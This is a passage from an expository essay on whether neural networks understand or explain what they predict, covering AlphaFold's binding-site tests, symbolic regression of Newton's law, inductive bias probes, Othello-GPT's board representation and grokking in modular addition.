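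Deep learning can now improve these predictions, but the gains depend heavily on existing knowledge of how genes work and on measured results of similar interventions. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) finds that predictions remain weak, especially for genome-wide experiments. A model that predicts effects well may also be of little help in finding causes. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a test in which models had to identify which gene experimenters had altered from the resulting changes in the cell. Three models built to predict effects did little better than chance on cell types that were new to them.

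### Inside or outside the training data

A popular but imprecise explanation for all these failures is that networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly, meaning they can fill in gaps between training examples but can't go beyond them. It is hard to define what counts as "between" training examples.

In an experiment that Freeborn describes, Marcus (2018) trained a small network on even numbers only to return whatever number it received. The network worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, which Marcus saw as a failure to extrapolate. Whether a number like 7 counts as inside the training data depends on how the numbers are written. In ordinary counting, 7 lies between 6 and 8. Calling the failure one of extrapolation makes more sense if the network receives the numbers in binary, where 6 is 0110, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. Every even number then ends in 0, so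 the network would never have seen a 1 in the last place during training.

Balestriero and colleagues (2021) used a standard definition from geometry, in which a prediction interpolates if the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs and extrapolates if it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

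In high dimensions, a new point almost always lies outside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose we sample N training points uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. For each training point, construct a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the centre to that point. Every point of the hull lies in at least one of these smaller balls, and each has at most 1/2ᵈ of the original ball's volume. The hull therefore fills at most N/2ᵈ of the original ball. With a billion training points and 100 dimensions, the chance that a new point from the same ball falls inside the hull is less than one in 10²¹. Even a small photograph has hundreds of dimensions, one for each pixel. If extrapolation means predicting outside the hull, networks that recognise new photographs extrapolate nearly all the time, and do it well.

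Real photographs, however, do not fill the space of possible images evenly. When a camera photographs a cup on a turntable, thousands of pixels change, but they all depend on the angle, so the pictures lie along a closed curve. François Chollet argued in 2019 that interpolation should often mean moving along such a curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold. For example, however many points are marked on a circle, a new point on it always lies outside their hull, because the hull's edges cut straight across the circle. Along the circle, though, the new point lies between two neighbours.

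Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, and that networks mostly interpolate on the manifold while extrapolating from the hull. He suspects that they are poor at going beyond the manifold. This is plausible, but the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation still fails as a test of whether a prediction is safe. If the invented hospital began to treat everyone, the forecast based on treatment alone would go out of date, even though every new patient would fall within the old data in both senses, because the records already include treated patients with severe and mild cases.

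A network can also predict correctly outside its training data. If it has learned the straight-line relation between a flagpole's height and its shadow, it will be right about a pole twice as tall as any in its training data, as long as the sun stays in the same position. In both cases, accuracy depends on whether the learned relation still holds, and we can't determine that from whether the new input lies inside or outside the training data.

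### Right once and right every time

The best current models still fail some easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

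Part of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on every question would get all four variants right only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the models have special difficulty with variants. It still matters for automation, because a process that repeats an easy step a thousand times will run into even rare errors.

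The exam also makes failures at easy things look more common than they are, because Kelly and colleagues built on a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. It is weak evidence about causal knowledge too, since only eight of the 544 questions test causal and counterfactual reasoning, while errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Causal knowledge would not do much to help a model that miscounts the mugs in a picture.

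The exam is more useful for checking claims of understanding, because an average over single tries can hide the cases where a model fails Freeborn's stability test.

### When prediction is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with someone in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Both care about rain. But the first only needs to know how likely rain is, while the second needs to know whether dancing causes it. If X is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the benefit of doing a little more of X is

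dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct benefit of the action, which depends on the value of Y. For example, an umbrella is worth carrying if it rains. The second term is the benefit from changing Y, which is zero for the umbrella because carrying one does not affect the rain. When the second term is zero, a good prediction of Y is all one needs to know about Y.

Evacuating a town, like carrying an umbrella, does not change the weather. Suppose that leaving causes 1 unit of harm and prevents 20 if the hurricane hits. Leaving is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a hit is above 5%, so the 80 scenarios out of 1,000 would be enough to justify it. People also need the causal knowledge that leaving keeps them safe, but the weather model does not have to provide it. Sending a pneumonia patient home is different, because the decision changes the patient's chance of survival.

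This rule is about the effect of the action and assumes that the prediction is accurate. A broader rule, which also covers the other failures, is that prediction is enough when new cases arise in the same way as the model's training and test cases, including whatever people will do because of the prediction. A network trained on a randomised trial can therefore be good enough for choosing a treatment, even without a model of how the treatment works, provided that the new patients resemble those in the trial. A network trained on ordinary hospital records may not be good enough, because doctors who follow its predictions change how new cases arise.

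## Whether an opaque model can give scientists an explanation

Scientists who use a network that predicts well usually also want to know why the thing it predicts happens. A network can help people understand this without understanding it itself, just as thermometers have helped people understand heat. Conversely, Freeborn thinks that networks often do understand, but that their understanding is "symbolically misaligned" with its target, which means roughly that the quantities inside the network don't match the terms scientists use. Such a network might understand proteins without helping biologists understand them.

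### Sullivan's case for opaque models

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model can help people understand something even if they can't follow its inner workings. Her argument starts from Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, which is not a neural network. Schelling wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are segregated, and used two kinds of coins to represent two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though every coin would stay put with only 30% of its neighbours like itself.

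One can learn this without knowing which coin moved when, or what language the simulation was written in. Sullivan concludes that ignorance of such details does not by itself prevent understanding. She accepts that a complete black box would be a problem. If we knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, we would learn very little about segregation.

Schelling's model shows how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences alone, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. To explain why actual cities are segregated, researchers also need evidence that such preferences influence where people move. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Nobody had this evidence when Schelling published the model. Studies in the early 1990s supplied a limited amount, which let researchers explain more with the model even though its rules had not changed.

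She then argues that deep networks are not complete black boxes either, because their developers know how they trained the networks and can partly check which features the networks use. To show that the link matters more than the remaining opacity, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

One network recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong, and they can use the network to explain to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy. Deep Patient, which was trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people, predicts 78 medical problems. Its link to these problems is weaker, because it seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. It did not predict uncomplicated diabetes well. Its developers attributed this to doctors often screening for diabetes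 at routine check-ups.

The third network predicts sexual orientation from pictures on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers saw this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

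The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't, because all three networks are equally opaque. To test whether opacity matters, we would have to compare an opaque model with a transparent one that has an equally strong link. The pneumonia project came close to this, since researchers noticed the asthma rule only in the system that printed its rules.

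### Whether the network contains an explanation

The philosophers Räz and Beisbart objected that Sullivan's examples don't get as far as explaining what actually happens. A doctor may learn from Deep Patient that a patient is likely to develop a disease, but not why. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, examines the simplest case, in which a scientist trains a network and it makes a correct prediction. He restates the prediction as an argument:

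1. The input correctly describes the present state of the system.
2. The later state depends on the present one in the way the network's function specifies.
3. So the later state is the one the network predicts.

To be an explanation, the argument would have to include something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The second premise may contain one, but the scientist usually cannot tell. Even if it does, the scientist must have good reason to accept the explanation and be able to reason with it.

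Forecasters know that a conventional weather simulation contains the relevant laws, because its programmers put in the equations for moving air. They don't know whether a network trained on past weather contains those laws. This uncertainty is a bigger problem than the network's complexity, since nobody can follow every step of a conventional simulation either.

Some of Sullivan's later statements bring the two sides closer. Sullivan writes that the higher-level features a model relies on are important, though its inner details are not. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) also accepts that people need more transparency when a mistaken conclusion could do more harm. Knowing that a network relies on asthma can be called knowledge of the model or of its link to the world, and the choice is partly a matter of words. But, as Beisbart points out,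 strong evidence that a network tracks correlations correctly would also reduce link uncertainty and still not amount to an explanation.

He agrees that scientists can use an opaque model to find parts of an explanation. In one study he discusses, researchers ran a learned model of the Earth's temperature with and without the effect of human greenhouse gas emissions, and it reproduced the observed warming only when that effect was included. This suggests that emissions are a cause of the warming, provided that the input doesn't also stand in for some other cause missing from the model. The hospital's records present the same problem because they leave out severity.

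### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. Soft Machines' *AI and the problems of protein folding* explains that the model learned from more than 100,000 proteins with known shapes and from a much larger collection of related sequences from different species. The related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves.

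AlphaFold has now predicted about 215 million protein structures, and many headlines announced that it had solved the protein folding problem, but its output is the finished shape without the steps that lead to it. Biologists also want to know how the chain gets into that shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. That is far too many to try one by one, yet many real proteins fold in less than a second. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* contrasts AlphaFold with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which use only four variables. The equations predict the impulse and also explain it as the result of sodium rushing into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly.

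Biologists can still explain a lot once they know a protein's shape. For example, the enzyme CDK2 binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has negatively charged phosphate groups, and the pocket where it sits has positively charged amino acids that hold them in place. Anyone who knows the shape and some chemistry can explain why ATP stays there and predict that removing those amino acids should loosen it.

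This explanation would be the same if the shape came from X-ray images of a crystal, which also don't record how the chain folded. AlphaFold replaces a measurement here, and its opacity does little harm as long as there is good evidence that the shape is right. Sullivan's view fits this use well, and there is practical evidence for it too. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that researchers looking for molecules that bind to a protein did about as well with AlphaFold 2's structures as with experimental ones.

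Schuster (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Understanding Protein Folding with Machine Learning Models?* AlphaFold 2 is too complex and opaque to contribute directly to an explanation of folding. It has already helped scientists explain other things about proteins, but only after they did further work with its predictions.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Newer models, including AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with a smaller molecule bound to it, called a ligand. In a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 38% for the best earlier method. When the models were also given the location of the pocket where the ligand binds, AlphaFold 3 reached 93%, compared with about 60% for a conventional physics-based program.

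If these models have learned the forces that hold a ligand in place, their predictions should change when somebody removes those forces. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this on AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. They altered the 11 amino acids of CDK2 that touch ATP in three ways:

- They replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts with ATP.
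- They replaced all of them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket.
- They replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

All four models kept ATP in the same position after the glycine change. After the phenylalanine change, two of them still put it entirely inside the pocket, and some predictions had physically impossible overlaps between atoms. The third change did not move ATP out of the pocket either. Three of the models gave similar results on MEK1, a protein missing from their training data. The fourth had placed MEK1's ligand incorrectly even before the changes.

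Masters and colleagues simulated the motion of the atoms to check what should have happened. The probability of finding ATP bound was 0.61 in the normal CDK2 pocket, 0.42 after the glycine change, and 0.00 after each of the other two changes. The glycine test is therefore weak evidence against the models, since ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, but the other two tests are strong evidence.

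In another test, Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups one by one to glucose, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds with its protein. The simulated probability of binding was 0.91 for ordinary glucose, 0.81 with one methyl group, 0.06 with two and 0.00 with three or more. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out of the binding pocket only gradually, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. The researchers count Chai-1's response as the expected one, although it was too early by their own simulation.

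They also made the three kinds of changes to the pockets of 285 protein-ligand pairs and gave them to AlphaFold 3. Among the pairs it predicted with high confidence, it placed 78% of the ligands correctly in the normal proteins. After the changes, it still put 42% to 52% in the original position. So the model responded to some of the changes, but its confidence did not reliably indicate whether it had. The simulations covered only CDK2 and the glucose protein, so some of the other altered pockets may still bind their ligands.

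The likely cause is that most of the models look up related proteins and known structures as part of their input. A search for relatives of CDK2 probably returns the same ones after 11 of its roughly 300 amino acids have changed. In nature, close relatives of CDK2 usually have a working pocket for ATP, because evolution tends to remove those that don't. Resemblance to them is therefore a good sign of binding, but relying on it is a shortcut that fails when somebody deliberately alters the pocket. A benchmark of such models, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, also found that their accuracy depends strongly on how similar a case is to their training data.

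A biologist who used one of these models to find which amino acids hold ATP in place could therefore get a wrong answer. If the prediction stayed the same whichever amino acids the biologist altered, none of them would seem to matter. The link is strong when the question is where ATP sits in normal CDK2, but weak when the question is what keeps it there. Masters and colleagues discovered this without looking inside the networks, which supports Sullivan, but her critics are also partly right, because explaining the result required knowing what information the networks use.

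### From a trained network to a formula

Another approach is to replace the network with something people can read. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, such as a trained network's outputs. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used it to recover Newton's law of gravity from the motions of the solar system.

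Their data gave the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every half hour for 33 years. For each pair of bodies, a network computed a force from their relative position and two adjustable numbers that served as their masses. The program then added up the forces on each body and divided by its mass to get its acceleration:

aᵢ = (Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ) / mᵢ

Training on the first 30 years adjusted both the network and the masses until the predicted accelerations matched the real ones. The error at each step was only about 0.2%, but the errors accumulated, and the predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months.

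The researchers then took 500 examples of the network's forces and searched for a formula that used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The search tried more than 100 million formulas and scored them by how much accuracy they gained for each increase in complexity. The winner was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the two bodies and r its length, so the force weakens with the square of the distance. When the researchers put this formula in place of the network and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The predicted orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The formula was thus more accurate than the network it came from, because the preference for simplicity had removed some of the network's errors.

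Some masses remained uncertain. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its mass can be inferred from the data only through its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons and barely affect the other bodies in the data, so their masses are hard to identify.

A physicist can use the formula to answer what-if questions about the orbits, and it applies to galaxies as well, where the network would be useless. This is explanatory understanding by Beisbart's standards, but he describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out". The division by mass is Newton's second law of motion, and the researchers also built in the third, which makes the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. The network only had to learn how the force depends on position and mass. Even this was easier than it sounds, because the researchers expressed distances, masses and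 the strength of the force as logarithms. Newton's law then becomes a simple sum:

log F = log G + log M₁ + log M₂ − 2 log r

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not have worked without such assumptions. Recovering the law and the masses together from real observations is still an achievement, and Newton also needed laws of motion to infer a force from orbits.

When fewer assumptions are built into a model, its results are harder to interpret. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a network that learned about gravity without restrictions on the form of its equations. Its internal variables were mixtures of the distance r and its rate of change, dr/dt. The researchers could recognise these mixtures because they already knew which two quantities to compare them with. Other researchers fitted formulas to a transformer (the type of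 network behind language models) that had learned to predict orbits, and did not recover Newton's law.

Symbolic regression also works only if there is a short formula to find. In *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg sees no reason to assume that simple theories cover all of reality. Protein folding may be a case that no simple theory covers. Biologists could then still explain particular things about proteins, such as why ATP stays in its pocket, but without a formula for deriving a protein's shape from its sequence.

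## Whether networks learn the laws behind their data

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity with a network that already had his laws of motion built in. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary transformer, with no physics built in, could learn the law just by being trained to predict orbits. The transformer predicted the orbits almost perfectly, but they found no sign that it had learned the law.

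### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. For each system, they recorded the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals as one sequence of 1,000 observations. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next entry in these sequences. The training set held 20 billion tokens, one for each coordinate.

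On solar systems outside the training data, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect. A planet moves little in a week, so even a guess that it stays put would have a high R², but the network did much better than that guess.

To see whether the network could use Newton's law (a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r), the researchers fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, to output the force on a planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

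They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample.

Symbolic regression always returns some formula, however bad the predictions are. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the predicted forces do not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network has learned five other laws.

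The network still got the force wrong in tests where unknown masses could not be the reason. In the main simulations, the force depends on the planets' masses, but planets do not noticeably pull on anything else, so no network could work out their masses from the orbits (the problem that Lemos and colleagues had with Mercury and Venus). In the test on our solar system, the researchers removed the masses from the problem by rescaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions around their common centre are enough to determine both masses. The formula was then m₁/eʳ, which at least gets weaker with distance but is still wrong.

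### What carries over to a new task

Physicists can use Newton's laws to calculate more than force, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. Someone with a good theory can draw many conclusions from a few observations, so the probe tests how a network generalizes from a few examples.

The simplest version uses a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token is a step to the right, a step to the left or a pause. "Right, right, left" and "right, pause, pause" both end at position 2. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, and record its answers for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 random labellings. The labels follow no pattern, so the only thing that can carry over from one sequence to another is the walker's position. The probe has two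 measures:

- Respecting state: P(same answer | same state)
- Distinguishing state: 1 − P(same answer | different states)

The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that output 0 for every sequence would score perfectly on the first measure and as badly as possible on the second, which has no counterpart in Freeborn's stability test.

The transformer's top prediction for the walker's next step was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing state. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All these networks had learned to predict the sequences well, so the prediction score alone would not have revealed the difference.

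For orbits, where the state varies continuously, the labels were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The researchers compared the network's answers with those of a method that used the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones.

Fine-tuning changes a network, so a network with a low score may still contain the state, in a form that a few examples are not enough to exploit. But people often adapt large networks to new tasks by fine-tuning them, and the scores predict how well that works. In the board game Othello, networks with better scores were also better at learning new tasks, such as telling which colour has more discs.

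### Two past positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that this transformer did not learn Newton's law and look for the reason, starting with how it represents positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of 768 numbers, random at first. When training starts, neighbouring bins are therefore no more related than bins at opposite ends of the solar system.

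Training only partly repaired this. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear formula for recovering the coordinates from these lists had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network without a good map of space cannot work out distances reliably, and so cannot work out gravity. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the network predicted positions very accurately and might store the map in a form that no linear formula can recover.

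Using fewer bins gives a better map but less precise positions. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But then, when the network predicts far ahead using its own outputs as inputs, small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

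The network still did not compute forces. The last change was to its context length, the number of past positions it receives. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t) Δt²

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms carry the planet straight on at its present speed, and the third bends its path towards the star. A network that receives only two positions needs some way to calculate that bend. A network that receives a hundred can instead fit an ellipse through them and follow it round.

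Liu and colleagues then checked which quantities a linear formula could recover from each network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

| Quantity recovered (R²) | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Both had enough information to use either method. Two positions give the planet's velocity, and its position and velocity determine the whole ellipse if the star's pull is known.

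Every star in these experiments had the same pull, so its strength was known. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the stars range from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the Sun. A network can't infer a star's mass from two positions, so it would need at least a third. The people who chose two positions also knew that Newton's equation needs only a starting position and velocity. Their choice therefore gave the network a hint about the answer, though a much smaller one than the laws of motion that Lemos and colleagues built in.

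### The more accurate network has the worse grip on force

The Keplerian network predicted better over long horizons because, Liu and colleagues explain, fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Suppose each recorded position is off by about 0.01, in units where the planet is at distance 1 and moves at speed 1. With a time step of 0.2, a velocity calculated from two positions is then off by about 7%, and the predicted orbit soon drifts from the true one. A fit through a hundred positions averages out most of these errors.

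Anyone who chose between the two networks by their accuracy would therefore have picked the one that represents force less well. This would be a reasonable choice for predicting undisturbed orbits, because the elliptical orbit of one planet around a fixed star follows exactly from Newton's laws.

If a collision suddenly changed the planet's velocity, the Newtonian network should need only two positions after the collision to predict the new orbit. The Keplerian network should spend a long time fitting one ellipse to a mixture of positions from the old and new orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has the mechanism can cope with situations entirely unlike its training data.

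High accuracy, then, is compatible with either mechanism, and the two networks learned different ones because their designers gave them different inputs.

### Decoding a quantity and showing that a network uses it

The names "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" are based on evidence from linear probes, small programs that researchers train to recover a quantity from a network's activations. This evidence does not satisfy Freeborn's fourth criterion, because the network may not use what a probe finds. Suppose the network that predicts recovery in the invented hospital also received each patient's bed number. A probe could recover the number from the first layer even if the next layer multiplied it by zero.

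A probe can also do some of the work itself. If we rearrange the equation above, the acceleration is approximately

**a**(t) ≈ [**r**(t + Δt) − 2**r**(t) + **r**(t − Δt)] / Δt²

The pull along each axis is a linear function of three positions, the two past ones and the predicted next one. If the activations contain these positions, a linear probe could compute the direction and size of the pull along each axis, whatever method the network used. The overall strength of the force is not a linear function of the positions, so recovering it is better evidence that the network has learned the law.

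To test whether the network uses the force, researchers could change its activations until the probe's estimate of the force doubles, then run the remaining layers. At distance 1 and with a time step of 0.2, the predicted next position should move about 0.04 towards the star. If the prediction didn't change, the network would be using something else. Liu and colleagues list their reliance on linear probes as a limitation of their work.

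### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers have tested networks that learned Othello in this way. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Telling which moves are legal requires knowing the colours of discs all over the board.

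In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It had to predict each next move from only the list of squares played so far, without being given the rules or shown a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers also trained a version without any games that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That version still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so memorization can't explain the result.

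They then trained probes to recover the board from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe was not just working out the board from the list of moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well after all if they are trained to detect the right distinction. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and white is to move, and no linear formula can express this either-or condition.

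To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a board with one square altered, for instance with a white disc turned black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. When the altered board was a position that cannot occur in any legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

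The strongest evidence comes from the impossible positions, where the network correctly predicts which moves would be legal on boards that no legal game could reach. This counts against the sceptic's premise that a system fitted to data represents only correlations in those data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) also treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of an internal model of something outside the network.

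Later work complicates the picture without overturning it:

- Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that networks use the encoded board only in certain layers and at certain stages of a game.
- *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that Li and colleagues had to alter several layers in a row to get the full effect, because many layers both build the board and use it. Altering a single layer still had some effect.
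- Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board's layout from them with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples. This shows that the finding is not peculiar to one network, though it is again evidence from decoding.
- *MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks that learned several versions of the rules. For one pair of versions, the probes pointed in only moderately similar directions, yet changes made with the probe for the classic game steered the network about as well in the other version. The similarity of two encodings was therefore a poor guide to whether the network used them in the same way.

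### "Enough of" the board

Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about Othello. Their transformer also predicted legal moves well, but on the inductive bias probe it scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. Learning to predict moves did not make this network more likely to use the board in new tasks.

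They suspected that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. To check, they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. On the probe, too, all the networks were more likely to confuse two boards that allow the same moves than two that do not.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues examined what a trained network represents while it does the task it learned, and Vafa and colleagues examined what a network relies on when it learns a different task from a hundred examples. A network could represent a nearly complete board in its middle layers and still rely mainly on the list of legal moves when trained on a new task, because its last layers produce that list. Training on legal moves also does not require a network to distinguish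 boards that allow the same moves. Failing to distinguish them is a weakness only when someone wants to use the network for another purpose, such as determining who is winning.

### How freely researchers may translate

The experiments with altered boards are an example of a method called causal abstraction. Researchers propose a simple algorithm, such as "keep track of the board, then list the moves it allows", and a mapping between its variables and the network's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network, which is Pearl's do(X=x) applied to the network itself. If both give the same result every time, the algorithm is a correct summary of how the network works.

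The method depends on what counts as a translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm if the translation may be as complicated as we like. A match is then no evidence that the network uses that algorithm, because a complicated enough translation can carry out the algorithm itself, just as a powerful enough probe could compute the Othello board from the moves.

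Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, because they assume that networks encode information linearly. But causal abstraction does not require that assumption, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The linear encoding found by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg is therefore important. Li and colleagues had used a nonlinear probe, which is more able to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, although its failure on the untrained network makes this less of a concern. A linear encoding also makes it possible to change the network's moves by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations.

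### An exact algorithm for clock arithmetic

Researchers have worked out nearly every step of what one network does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 110 + 5 gives 2. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers.

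The network soon got all the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. But after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

The trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a circle with 113 marks, 110 is almost a full turn, and five more marks take us past the top to mark 2. The network works with sines and cosines of the angles. For an angular step w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it uses the identity

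cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

A single value of k would be unreliable, because the correct answer would score 1 and, whatever the value, some wrong answer would score 0.998. This network uses five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

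Experiments that altered the network support this account, as does the decoding evidence. When the researchers removed any one of the five values from the network's outputs, its performance got clearly worse. When they removed everything except the five, its error fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in its main layer with the formulas the account predicts, and its accuracy stayed the same.

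Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the algorithm developed. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the algorithm, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, drove this shift by favouring the algorithm, which needs smaller parameters than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network only memorised.

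Other networks solve the same problem somewhat differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found different circuits when they changed the type of network or the training settings, and looks for a common algorithm behind them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds sines and cosines in a simpler kind of network too, and attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that happen to start out well placed come to dominate the others.

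### Testing the fractured understanding hypothesis

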